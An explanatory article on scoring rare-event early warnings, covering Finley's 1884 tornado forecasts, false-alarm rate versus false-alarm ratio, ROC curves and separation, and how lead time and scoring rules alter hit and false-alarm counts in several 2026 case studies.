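# Lead time and false alarms in forecasting rare events, and when ROC curves mislead

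## Hits, false alarms, lead time and the ROC curve

An early-warning forecast predicts a damaging event before it starts, so that people can act. Tornado warnings are a familiar example. Hospitals use similar alarms for patients about to deteriorate, and economists build models that flag countries close to a banking crisis. The time between the alarm and the start of the event is the lead time, and the forecaster usually has some control over it.

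If a forecaster warns a town about a possible tornado a day ahead, schools can close and the hospital can move its patients. With an hour's warning, most people can still reach a shelter, but they have little time for anything else. Waiting gives the forecaster more evidence, though. An hour ahead, radar may show the storm itself, whereas a day ahead the forecaster has only a broad weather pattern to go on, and many days with that pattern pass without a tornado. The earlier forecast is therefore more likely to be wrong, either because a tornado arrives without warning or because the town shuts down for nothing. Anyone who builds or judges an early-warning forecast needs to know how much a longer lead time increases each kind of error.

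That takes a way of counting errors, and the usual one goes back to an argument about tornadoes in 1884.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of that year Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps tried to forecast tornadoes in 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how, twice a day, he used the 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. weather maps to declare each district favorable or unfavorable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. Those eight hours were the forecast horizon, the period that a forecast covers. A "favorable" forecast counted as correct if observers reported a funnel cloud whose path lay clearly inside the district during that period. Finley had over 800 reporting stations but thought them too few for the territory, so some of his apparent false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

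A yes-or-no forecast of this kind can end in four ways. If the forecaster gave an alarm, the event either followed (a hit) or did not (a false alarm). If the forecaster gave none, the event either came anyway (a miss) or stayed away (a correct rejection). Finley's three months of forecasts, added together, look like this:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
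| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct rejections | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The common measures of a warning system are all ratios of these numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Finley's result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | events ÷ all forecasts | 51 ÷ 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Hit rate | hits ÷ events | 28 ÷ 51 = 54.9% |
| Miss rate | misses ÷ events | 23 ÷ 51 = 45.1% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ non-events | 72 ÷ 2,752 = 2.6% |
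| False-alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ alarms | 72 ÷ 100 = 72% |
| Precision | hits ÷ alarms | 28 ÷ 100 = 28% |
| Accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all forecasts | 2,708 ÷ 2,803 = 96.6% |

Finley judged the forecasts by accuracy, which was 96.6%, but a person who looked at no weather map and forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Two months later the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert objected that Finley had counted forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes "as of equal difficulty", although tornadoes were highly exceptional. *Finley's Tornado Predictions* (Halbert, 2021) reprints the passage. In a letter to *Science* that August, a writer who signed only as "G." said that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event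 forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes the letter.

Accuracy can even rise when a forecaster throws information away. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, considers what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin for each tornado forecast and kept only those that came up heads. About 14 hits and 37 false alarms would remain. Accuracy would rise to 97.4%, while the share of tornadoes forecast would fall by half.

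Finley's forecasts still showed real skill. Scattering 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would produce fewer than two hits on average. Finley had 28, which Ebert and Milne put at a little over fifteen times the chance figure. Accuracy is the wrong measure of this skill because the 2,680 correct rejections far outnumber all the other outcomes combined.

### False-alarm rate and false-alarm ratio

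In the table, Finley's forecasts have a false-alarm rate of 2.6% but a false-alarm ratio of 72%. Both measures have the same numerator, the 72 false alarms. The rate divides it by the number of occasions without a tornado, which gives the chance of an alarm when no tornado is coming. The ratio divides it by the total number of alarms, which gives the chance that an alarm is false, and this is what a farmer who has just heard a warning needs to know.

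The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio differ so much because tornadoes are rare. Suppose Finley had added 2,000 quiet occasions, with no tornado forecast and none observed. The false-alarm rate would drop from 2.6% to 1.5%, but the ratio would still be 72%, because none of the added occasions had an alarm. When events are rare, a forecaster can therefore have a low false-alarm rate even if most of the alarms are false.

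Specialists also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls* gave the national "false alarm rate" for US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, but that figure is the ratio, meaning that only about one warning in four came true. A correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), fixed the term and surveyed how others used it. Of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007 that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

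Other names vary too, so it is always worth checking how an author calculated a figure. The hit rate is called "sensitivity" in medicine, "recall" in machine learning and "probability of detection" in meteorology, while precision is also called "positive predictive value". Ebert and Milne point out that some writers use "hit rate" to mean accuracy. For Finley's forecasts, the hit rate is 55% and the accuracy is 97%.

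### Building a ROC curve

Finley's table gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. But a yes-or-no forecast is usually based on a score that is higher when the event looks more likely. The score may be a probability, the output of a statistical model or just the forecaster's sense of how bad the map looks. The forecaster gives an alarm when the score is above some threshold. A different threshold would produce a different set of alarms from the same scores, with a different hit rate and false-alarm rate. The ROC curve (for receiver, or relative, operating characteristic) plots the hit rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) for every threshold.

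The method comes from the theory of detecting signals in noise. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory, and part of the psychologists' work was studying how well people pick out signals on radar screens. According to Glahn (2004), the meteorologist Ian Mason built on John Swets's work to apply the method to weather forecasting. In *Integrated verification procedures for forecasts and warnings*, Mason (1999) lists his own 1982 paper as the first refereed paper to do so.

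An ROC curve can be drawn by hand from ten invented cases. A forecaster scores the flood danger on a river from 0 to 100 on each of ten days, and the river floods on four of them. The table lists the days from highest to lowest score. In each row, the last two columns give the result of setting the threshold just below that day's score, so that day and all the days above it bring an alarm.

| Score | Outcome | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
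|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | flood | 1/4 | 0/6 |
| 81 | flood | 2/4 | 0/6 |
| 74 | no flood | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 66 | flood | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 58 | no flood | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 45 | no flood | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 37 | flood | 4/4 | 3/6 |
| 29 | no flood | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 18 | no flood | 4/4 | 5/6 |
| 7 | no flood | 4/4 | 6/6 |

When the threshold is above 92, there are no alarms, so there are no hits or false alarms and the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold drops past the days one at a time, the curve rises by a quarter for each flood day and moves right by a sixth for each dry day. It reaches the top right corner when all the days have alarms.

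Each point on the curve is an operating point, the pair of hit rate and false-alarm rate that one threshold gives. With a threshold of 60, the forecaster catches three of the four floods and gives a false alarm on one of the six dry days. The fourth flood scored only 37, so a threshold low enough to catch it also gives false alarms on the dry days that scored 58 and 45. The curve shows this trade-off, but not whether catching the fourth flood is worth two more false alarms.

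The diagonal from corner to corner is where worthless forecasts lie. Someone who gives alarms by lottery on 30% of days will, in the long run, give them on 30% of flood days and 30% of dry days, and a lottery with other odds lands elsewhere on the same line. Mason explains the diagonal with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds of the event after an alarm = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

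On the diagonal the two rates are equal, so the fraction is 1 and an alarm doesn't change the odds. For Finley the fraction is about 21. An alarm raised the odds of a tornado from roughly 1:54 to 28:72, the two counts in the alarm row of Finley's table.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the ROC curve in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event case. The invented example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a flood day and a dry day. The floods that scored 92 and 81 scored higher than all six dry days, the one that scored 66 scored higher than five, and the one that scored 37 scored higher than three. The flood day therefore has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83. This equals the area under the curve because each dry day adds a strip one-sixth wide and as high as the share of floods that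 outscored it. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

With only four floods, each one accounts for a quarter of the hit rate on the vertical axis, so a little luck can change the curve considerably. For this reason, the US Space Weather Prediction Center's *ROC (Receiver Operating Characteristic) curves* page includes the number of events with each plot of the center's solar flare forecasts.

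Mason's example from Canberra has more data behind it: 364 forecasts of the probability of rain, with rain following on 82 occasions.

| Alarm if the forecast probability is at least | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 51% |
| 20% | 77% | 28% |
| 30% | 62% | 15% |
| 50% | 28% | 4% |

Given the same forecasts, a user who hates getting wet would act at a 10% chance of rain and accept false alarms on half the dry afternoons, while someone for whom precautions are expensive might wait for 50% and miss most of the rain.

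### Separation

Signal detection theory also explains why ROC curves bend as they do. It treats the scores of event and non-event cases as two overlapping distributions, with event cases tending to score higher. The hit rate is the share of event cases that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-event cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The further apart the distributions are, the higher the hit rate the forecaster can get for a given false-alarm rate.

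The usual measure of that distance is the separation, d′ ("d-prime"), which is the gap between the average scores of events and non-events in standard deviations. If the heaps are bell-shaped and equally wide, d′ can be calculated from a single four-outcome table. In one of Mason's examples, the hit rate is 89.2%, which puts the threshold 1.24 standard deviations below the average event score. The false-alarm rate is 16.6%, which puts the same threshold 0.97 standard deviations above the average non-event score. Adding the two distances gives a d′ of 2.21. The same calculation for Finley gives about 2.1. When d′ is zero, the heaps coincide and the curve is the diagonal. As d′ grows, the curve bows toward the top left corner. Mason says that real data usually depart somewhat from the assumption of equal width.

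### Where lead time comes in

Forecasters issued all the Canberra forecasts at six in the morning, for the hours from noon to six in the evening. Only the threshold changes from one row of that table to the next. The four-outcome table doesn't record time either. Glahn (2005) remarks that, for tornado warnings, it holds "all the non–time dependent information". An alarm ten minutes before the tornado and one ten hours before it can both count as hits.

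This causes problems because changing the lead time has a different effect from moving the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Changing the lead time can increase or decrease both misses and false alarms, because the evidence usually improves as the event gets closer.

In May 1884, for example, Finley's morning forecasts covered the sixteen hours from 7 a.m., and his afternoon forecasts covered the eight hours from 3 p.m. Murphy reprints the counts for each set separately, and the error rates can be calculated from them.

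| May 1884 | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast at 7 a.m., for 16 hours | 7 of 10 = 70% | 19 of 530 = 3.6% |
| Forecast at 3 p.m., for 8 hours | 6 of 14 = 43% | 2 of 544 = 0.4% |

Finley's afternoon forecasts missed a smaller share of the tornadoes than his morning forecasts and gave far fewer false alarms. This is limited evidence about the effect of lead time, because there were very few tornadoes and the morning forecasts covered longer periods as well as starting earlier. The two sets also do not quite match. The morning periods should contain the afternoon ones, yet they include fewer tornadoes, and there are 18 fewer morning forecasts, which is one day's worth.

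Still, this is the pattern that "both error rates move together" should describe, where the two errors are misses and false alarms. In May 1884 hits became more frequent and false alarms became rarer, so the forecasts moved up and to the left on the ROC plot. Lowering the threshold makes both hits and false alarms more frequent, which is a move up and to the right along a single ROC curve. Unless the difference was due to luck, no single curve can pass through both the morning and afternoon forecasts.

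## Deciding what counts as a timely hit and as a false alarm

Finley's forecasts were fairly easy to score because each one covered a fixed district for a fixed number of hours, so it belonged in exactly one of the table's four boxes. Most modern warning systems run continuously. A river gauge may update its score every few minutes, and its alarm may sound, stop and sound again. A flood may follow at any time or not at all. To count hits and false alarms in a record like this, someone first has to decide which alarms go with which events, and different decisions can give very different results for the same alarms.

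### When the event starts

To measure lead time, a scorer has to decide when the event started. This is difficult when an event comes and goes. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (Yi and Seo, 2026) uses sensors on South Korean expressways that classify the road surface every minute. On a cold night the reading can switch between "wet" and "ice" many times. If every switch to ice were a new event, many events would be easy to predict, because the road was icy a few minutes earlier. Yi and Seo therefore merged periods of ice less than 60 minutes apart and ignored any merged period with under 10 minutes of ice in total, which left 2,427 icing events.

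Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues faced the same problem with grapevine mildew in *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026). A period of disease risk lasts several days, so a model can be right most of the time by repeating yesterday's status, without ever predicting the start of a new period. The researchers therefore count an event only on the first day of risk after a minimum disease-free gap.

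The source of the event record also matters. The researchers had no inspections of the vines, so they inferred disease risk from records of fungicide treatment. Growers may spray at much the same time every year, whatever the weather. In the test year, a forecast based only on the usual monthly pattern caught six of the eight events. The best calendar-only models caught seven, and models using only environmental data did much worse. A warning counted as a hit may therefore have predicted the spraying rather than the mildew.

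Forecasters must also decide whether an alarm that comes after the event has started counts as a hit. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) divide US tornadoes into those with a warning before they began, those with a warning only while they were under way, and those with no warning. Until October 2007, the National Weather Service counted the first two groups as detected. Brooks and Correia point out that under this rule, a system that warned of every tornado only after it formed would have a perfect hit rate. In 2016, 50% of tornadoes had a warning beforehand and another 14% had one only after they began, so the hit rate for that year is either 50% or 64%, depending on the rule.

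### Horizon, minimum lead and earliest alarm

The forecast horizon is the period a forecast covers, and the lead time is how long before the event the first alarm comes. Every 30 minutes, Yi and Seo's model estimated the probability that ice would form within the next six hours. With this six-hour horizon, the lead time could be anywhere from a few minutes to almost six hours. When they set the threshold to catch 80% of icing events, the median lead time was 246 minutes. With a three-hour horizon, it was 151 minutes.

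A lead time close to the horizon can result from alarming too often. With the three-hour horizon, an alarm that never switched off would get a lead time of 150 to 180 minutes for almost every event, because the first check in the three-hour window falls in that range. Yi and Seo also tested a crude rule based only on road temperature. At the same 80% hit rate, its median lead time was 157 minutes, compared with 151 for the full model, but it gave 15.7 false alarms per station per day, compared with the full model's 4.0.

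The minimum useful lead time depends on the user's needs. Tokamaks are doughnut-shaped machines that hold hot plasma in a magnetic field for fusion research. Sometimes the plasma collapses suddenly, and the heat and forces from this disruption can damage the machine. In *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026) require an alarm at least 40 milliseconds before a disruption, because the protection system planned for the ITER reactor needs about that long to activate. If the alarm comes only 30 milliseconds ahead, the disruption counts as a miss. An operator who wanted to shut the plasma down gently would need a longer minimum lead time.

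This deadline is separate from the horizon that Koshizuka and Yaguchi use to train their models. For example, a model can be trained to recognize disruptions up to 120 milliseconds away and tested at a deadline of 40 milliseconds. The horizon should be at least as long as the deadline. Their models ranked the dangerous plasmas less well at longer deadlines, but the decline was smaller when the horizon reached as far as the deadline.

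An alarm can also come too early to count. Yi and Seo count a road-ice alarm as false if it comes earlier than their horizon allows, so with a six-hour horizon, an alarm seven hours before the ice is false. Dimitrovski and colleagues want a warning three to seven days ahead, so an alarm can be too early or too late. Koshizuka and Yaguchi set no early limit, so any alarm before the deadline is a hit if the plasma later disrupts. One of their models had learned only whether a tokamak run would end in a disruption, not when. On two of the three tokamaks, its successful alarms came a median of more than a second before the disruption, but its scores often rose early in normal runs too and set off false alarms.

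Having no limit on how early a warning can come is less of a problem for tokamaks, because the runs in this study lasted at most about ten seconds. Under the same rule, an economist who predicted a banking crisis every year for twenty years would get full credit once one occurred.

### Repeated alarms and non-events

An alarm that sounds for an hour, stops, and then sounds again could count as one alarm or two, or as dozens if the system checks its threshold every few minutes. The three 2026 studies described so far handle this differently, and so does a fourth. Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass (2026), in *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment*, predicted breakdowns in simulated refrigerators.

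| Study | When an event counts as warned | How repeated alarms count | What makes one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koshizuka and Yaguchi (tokamaks) | An alarm comes at least 40 milliseconds ahead | One alarm per disruption is correct and any others are false | Each separate alarm that is late, surplus or in a normal run |
| Yi and Seo (road ice) | An alarm comes within the horizon | Each half-hourly check counts separately | Each check with an alarm but no new ice within the horizon |
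| Benamirouche and colleagues (refrigerators) | An alarm stays on without a break until the failure | An unbroken run is one alarm | Each run with no failure within the horizon, however long it lasts |
| Dimitrovski and colleagues (vineyards) | An alarm comes three to seven days ahead | Daily alarms form episodes | An episode that is wrong by more than a near miss |

These rules mean the false-alarm counts can't be compared directly. With a six-hour horizon and an 80% hit rate, Yi and Seo's model gave 3.57 false alarms per station per day. That could mean three or four brief false alarms a day, or a single one that lasted almost two hours. Benamirouche and colleagues would count the two-hour alarm once, but they would also count a week-long one once, so their total doesn't show how much of the time a healthy refrigerator would be under a false alarm. Their rule for hits is strict, though.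 If an alarm stays on for three days but switches off an hour before the breakdown and stays off, the breakdown counts as a miss.

The false-alarm rate also requires a count of non-events. In a continuous record, a non-event could be an hour, a day, a hospital patient or a storm. Koshizuka and Yaguchi avoid this choice by dividing false alarms by time, which gives the number per 24 hours of normal operation. This figure can mislead when the record is short. One of their models gave 4,647 false alarms per 24 hours on a tokamak called Alcator C-Mod, but the test data contained only about seven minutes of normal operation, so the model actually raised around 22 false alarms.

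Their false-alarm figure also leaves out runs that ended in a disruption. A late alarm therefore lowers the precision but does not change the number of false alarms per 24 hours.

### One alarm record, three sets of rules

An invented example shows how much the rules can matter. A river alarm checks the water every hour from Monday to Sunday. The river floods briefly at noon on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday.

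| Alarms | What followed | Time from alarm to flood |
|---|---|---|
| Monday at 6, 7 and 8 a.m. | Flood on Monday | 6, 5 and 4 hours |
| Tuesday at 2, 3, 4 and 5 a.m. | No flood within 24 hours | – |
| Wednesday at 11 a.m. | Flood on Wednesday | 1 hour |
| Thursday at 6 p.m. | Flood on Friday | 18 hours |
| None | Flood on Sunday | – |

Three people score this record:

- **Lenient:** an alarm is correct if a flood follows within 24 hours. Consecutive alarms count as one episode.
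- **Two-hour minimum:** the same, except that the alarm must come at least two hours before the flood.
- **Strict:** the alarm must come between two and twelve hours before the flood, and each hourly alarm counts separately.

All three measure lead time from the first correct alarm before each flood, and average it over the floods that had one.

| Rules | Hit rate | False alarms | Mean lead time |
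|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 of 4 | 1 | 8.3 hours |
| Two-hour minimum | 2 of 4 | 2 | 12 hours |
| Strict | 1 of 4 | 6 | 6 hours |

With the two-hour minimum, Wednesday's alarm is too late, so the flood counts as a miss and the alarm counts as false. Under the strict rules, Thursday's alarm isn't a hit either, because it is too early, and the four alarms on Tuesday morning count as four false alarms instead of one.

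The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a non-event. Under the lenient rules, 84 of the week's 168 hourly checks had no flood in the next 24 hours, assuming the following Monday was dry. The alarm sounded at four of those, a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. If we count whole days instead, three days had no flood and the alarm sounded on two of them, a rate of 67%. One of the two is Thursday, even though Thursday's alarm correctly warned of Friday's flood.

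### Averaging the lead time

In the example, the mean lead time rose from 8.3 to 12 hours under the stricter rules because they excluded Wednesday's one-hour warning from the average, not because any alarm came earlier.

An alternative is to keep every event in the average and give each miss a lead time of zero. The means are then 6.25 hours for the lenient rules, 6 hours for the two-hour minimum and 1.5 hours for the strict rules. This avoids rewarding a system for its misses, but it mixes two different things:

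mean lead time with misses as zero = share of events warned in advance × mean lead time of those events

The average can therefore rise because warnings come earlier or because more events have a warning, and the number alone doesn't reveal which.

US tornado statistics had this problem. Before October 2007, the Weather Service gave a lead time of zero to every tornado without an advance warning. Brooks and Correia separated the official average into the share of tornadoes with an advance warning and the mean lead time for those tornadoes. That lead time was about 18.8 minutes between 1986 and 2011, with no significant trend, but the share rose from 26% in 1986 to 72% in 2003. Multiplying each share by 18.8 minutes gives an official average of about 5 minutes in 1986 and 13.5 minutes in 2003. The average rose by more than eight minutes because forecasters were warning of many more tornadoes,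 about as far ahead as before.

The same effect makes warnings of strong tornadoes look earlier than warnings of weak ones. For many years after 2000, about 90% of tornadoes rated 3 on the Fujita damage scale had an advance warning, compared with 60–70% of those rated 0 or 1. When there was an advance warning, though, the mean lead time between 1986 and 2011 was between 18.7 and 19.3 minutes for every rating from 0 to 3. (The share and the lead time both fell after a change in warning practice in 2012, which a later section covers.)

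The Weather Service changed its rule in October 2007. It now divides each tornado into one-minute segments, gives each segment its own lead time and averages them. A segment without a warning still counts as zero. Suppose a warning comes 10 minutes before a tornado that has 21 segments, and covers all of them. The first segment has a lead time of 10 minutes and the last has 30, so the tornado's average is 20 minutes. This reflects the extra time that people further along the path have to prepare. But a long-lived tornado can have a longer official lead time than a brief one, even if both warnings came 10 minutes before the tornado formed. Brooks and Correia measured lead time to the start of each tornado so that they could compare all the years.

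Leaving out the missed events causes the opposite problem, because a system that catches only the easy events can appear to give early warnings. Benamirouche and colleagues first applied one general model to ten simulated refrigerators it had not been trained on, then adjusted the model to each refrigerator.

| | General model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 36 of 59 | 54 of 59 |
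| False alarms | 24 | 13 |
| Mean lead time, misses left out | 132.8 hours | 101.2 hours |
| Mean lead time, misses as zero | 81 hours | 93 hours |

The last row is calculated from the others, assuming that the published means are averages over the detected failures. By those means, the adjusted model gives over a day less warning than the original, but it gives more warning on average when missed failures are counted as zero.

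The average lead time may have fallen because the adjusted model caught extra failures with short lead times. If it warned of the original 36 failures as early as the general model did, the other 18 would have had a mean lead time of 38 hours, and no owner would have lost any warning time. The adjusted model may also have warned later of the original 36. Only a comparison of the two models on the same failures could settle this.

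### Scoring forecasts of civil unrest

Protest forecasts are harder to score than tornado forecasts, because a useful one has to give a place and a cause as well as a time. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes an automated system that began forecasting protests and strikes in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. EMBERS used tweets, news, blogs and economic data to produce about 40 alerts a day. Each alert gave a date, a place, the group expected to protest, the reason and a probability. Analysts at MITRE, an independent organization, compiled a list of actual protests from newspapers and checked the alerts against it.

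The lead time in these results is the number of days between the alert and the newspaper report of the protest. This differs from the usual definition, because the report may appear after the protest. If people protest on Monday, EMBERS sends an alert on Tuesday and the newspaper reports the protest on Wednesday, the lead time is one day. Such an alert may be useful to an analyst who would otherwise have learned of the protest from the newspaper, but it comes too late for a shopkeeper who wants to close before the crowd arrives.

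To match a protest, an alert had to come before the newspaper report, give the right country and predict a date within seven days of the actual one. A stricter version also required the predicted place to be within 300 kilometers of the protest. Each match received a quality score from 0 to 4, with up to one point each for the date, the place, the type of event and the group. The date score fell by a seventh of a point for each day of error. Under the looser rules, an alert with the wrong region, reason and group, and a date a full week out, could still count as a hit, although it would score only about 0.67.

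Several alerts could often match several protests, so the scoring program paired them one to one in the combination with the highest total quality. This favors the forecaster because it can match an earlier alert to a later protest and a later alert to an earlier protest. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried a version that kept alerts and protests in date order, which produced fewer matches and lower overall quality.

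Across the ten countries, EMBERS had a mean lead time of 8.88 days, a hit rate of 0.82, a precision of 0.69 and a mean quality of 3.11. Protests are common in these countries, so some alerts would match one by luck. For comparison, the researchers built a simple model that generated alerts from the rate of protests over the previous three months. EMBERS scored 1.0 quality points higher than this model with the 300-kilometer limit, but only about 0.4 points higher under the looser rules.

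*EMBERS at 4 years*, a later paper by Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), compares the system's results with the targets set by its funder, the US intelligence research agency IARPA.

| Target → result | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lead time (days) | 1 → 3.89 | 3 → 7.54 | 7 → 9.76 |
| Mean quality | 3.0 → 2.57 | 3.25 → 3.1 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Hit rate | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.80 → 0.79 |
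| Precision | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.65 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.87 |

EMBERS met its lead-time target most easily and missed its quality target every time. Muthiah and colleagues explain that organizers sometimes plan protests weeks ahead, and EMBERS could pick up their announcements. Another part of the system projected the pattern of recent protests into the future and was designed to issue its alerts two weeks ahead. The long average lead time is therefore weak evidence of how much notice EMBERS could give of a spontaneous protest.

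Planned protests also explain an odd result in the 2014 paper. As lead time grew, the quality of the alerts fell at first, as expected, but beyond a certain point it rose again. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the rise to sources such as Facebook event pages, which often give the date and place of a protest well in advance. The alerts with long lead times were about different protests from those with short lead times, and many of the protests forecast far ahead were easier to forecast. To measure how lead time itself affects the quality of alerts, a researcher has to score forecasts of the same events at several lead times.

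## How a change of lead time moves the two error rates

A warning system's lead time can get shorter for three reasons. The forecaster may make the forecast closer to the event, with newer evidence. The forecaster may raise the threshold, so that a rising score takes longer to set off the alarm. Or the alarms may stay the same while the evaluator starts to accept some that were previously rejected as too late.

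One way to shorten the lead time is to raise the alarm threshold. Suppose a river gauge's hourly score rises steadily from 30 five hours before a flood to 90 one hour before. A threshold of 50 triggers the alarm three hours before the flood, and a threshold of 80 triggers it one hour before. The higher threshold also avoids a false alarm on a wet day when the score peaks at 65, but it misses another flood whose score peaks at 70.

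In the previous section's river example, dropping the two-hour minimum lead time turned Wednesday's late alarm into a hit. Misses and false alarms both fell and the mean lead time got shorter, although the warnings people on the river received were no better than before.

| What changes | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster uses newer evidence | Can rise | Can fall | Can fall at the same time |
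| The forecaster raises the threshold | Fall or stay the same | Rise or stay the same | Fall or stay the same |
| The scorer accepts later alarms | Rise or stay the same | Fall or stay the same | Fall or stay the same |

Newer evidence and a looser scoring rule can produce the same improvement in the measured error rates, but only newer evidence makes the forecasts better. Anyone comparing two lead times should therefore check that both were scored by the same rules.

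The threshold row has two exceptions, both caused by the scoring rules. If an alarm can be too early to count as a hit, a higher threshold may delay it enough to make it one. If the scorer counts alarm episodes, a higher threshold can increase the number of false alarms. For example, a score that fluctuates between 60 and 85 all night gives one long episode at a threshold of 50 but several short ones at 80.

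In 2012, the share of US tornadoes with an advance warning and the lead time of warnings fell together, which suggests that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning.

### How newer evidence reduces both errors

The two overlapping distributions from signal detection theory show how both errors can fall at once. Suppose the scores of non-events have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of events have the same spread, but their average is higher by the separation, d′. Then:

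hit rate = share of a normal distribution more than (threshold − d′) standard deviations above its average

false-alarm rate = share of a normal distribution more than (threshold) standard deviations above its average

A day ahead, the evidence is weak and d′ is 1. The forecaster sets the threshold at 2.0, two standard deviations above the average non-event, so the false-alarm rate is 0.023. The threshold is one standard deviation above the average event, so the hit rate is only 0.16.

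At a lead time of one hour, d′ has grown to 2. The forecaster sets the threshold at 2.33, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.010. The average event scores 2, only a third of a standard deviation below the threshold, so the hit rate is 0.37.

With 100 events and 9,900 non-events, the day-ahead forecasts give about 16 hits and 225 false alarms, and the hour-ahead forecasts give about 37 hits and 99 false alarms. Waiting adds about 21 hits and removes about 126 false alarms. Whether that is worth losing 23 hours of notice depends on what people could do with the time.

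The forecaster didn't have to choose 2.33. The table shows what other thresholds would have done with the same hour-ahead evidence.

| Forecast | Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day ahead (d′ = 1) | 2.0 | 16 | 84 | 225 |
| Hour ahead (d′ = 2) | 1.0 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 |
| Hour ahead (d′ = 2) | 2.0 | 50 | 50 | 225 |
| Hour ahead (d′ = 2) | 2.33 | 37 | 63 | 99 |
| Hour ahead (d′ = 2) | 3.0 | 16 | 84 | 13 |

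A threshold of 2.0 catches more events than the forecast made a day ahead, with the same number of false alarms. A threshold of 3.0 gives fewer false alarms, with the same number of misses. Below 2.0 there are more false alarms than there were a day ahead, and above 3.0 there are more misses. The better evidence therefore reduces both errors only if the forecaster picks a threshold between 2.0 and 3.0.

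No day-ahead threshold can match the hour-ahead result. To catch 37 of the 100 events a day ahead, the forecaster would have to lower the threshold to 1.33 and accept about 900 false alarms instead of 99.

How much new evidence does it take to double the separation? If several pieces of evidence are independent and the forecaster combines them in the best way, the squares of their separations add up:

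combined d′² = d′² of the first piece + d′² of the second + …

The squares of the d′ values of independent readings add up, so four readings with a d′ of 1 give a combined d′ of 2, and sixteen give 4. Real readings are rarely independent, though. A river's level at four o'clock repeats most of the information in its level at three, so it adds less than the formula suggests. How quickly separation grows as an event approaches has to be estimated from data, such as tests of hospital sepsis alarms at several lead times.

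### Why each lead time has its own ROC curve

On a ROC plot, the day-ahead forecast is at a false-alarm rate of 0.023 and a hit rate of 0.16. The hour-ahead forecast is further left and higher, at 0.010 and 0.37. Joining these two points, even with points for a few more lead times, would not produce a ROC curve.

But the line from the hour-ahead point to the day-ahead point slopes downward, as it would for Finley's afternoon and morning forecasts. A ROC curve can't slope downward, because lowering the threshold never removes a hit.

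A forecaster also can't move along the joined line by changing the threshold. No threshold applied to day-ahead evidence reaches the hour-ahead point, because getting there requires waiting another 23 hours. The forecaster could reach the middle of the line by tossing a coin each time to decide whether to forecast a day ahead or an hour ahead, but then half the forecasts would give a day's notice and the other half would give only an hour's.

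The area under a line joining the points for different lead times is not an AUC. An AUC compares scores from a single forecast, but each point on this line comes from a different forecast. Where the line slopes downward, no single set of scores could have produced it, so the area can't be interpreted as a comparison of scores.

Each lead time has its own ROC curve. In this example, the AUC is 0.76 for the day-ahead curve and 0.92 for the hour-ahead curve. The hour-ahead curve is higher everywhere except at the corners, where all ROC curves meet. A forecaster moves along a curve by changing the threshold, and switches to the other curve when the evidence changes with the lead time.

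### Why more evidence can't lower the best curve

The hour-ahead curve was higher because the example assumed that d′ would grow. A more general argument comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem of 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the event is coming and that it is not. The lemma concerns the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing this evidence before an event ÷ chance of seeing it when no event is coming

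If a pressure drop happens before 30% of storms and on 10% of calm days, its likelihood ratio is 3. A forecaster gets the highest possible hit rate for any given false-alarm rate by issuing alarms when this ratio is above a threshold (the Neyman–Pearson lemma).

Suppose the forecaster still has yesterday's evidence and receives more today. The forecaster could ignore the new evidence and give the same alarms as before, so the best rule for the combined evidence must do at least as well at every false-alarm rate. The new evidence therefore can't lower the best possible ROC curve, though it may leave it unchanged.

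The argument is about the best possible forecast for one set of events. A real forecast benefits only if the forecaster keeps the older evidence and uses all of it well, the two forecasts cover the same events, and the threshold suits the new scores.

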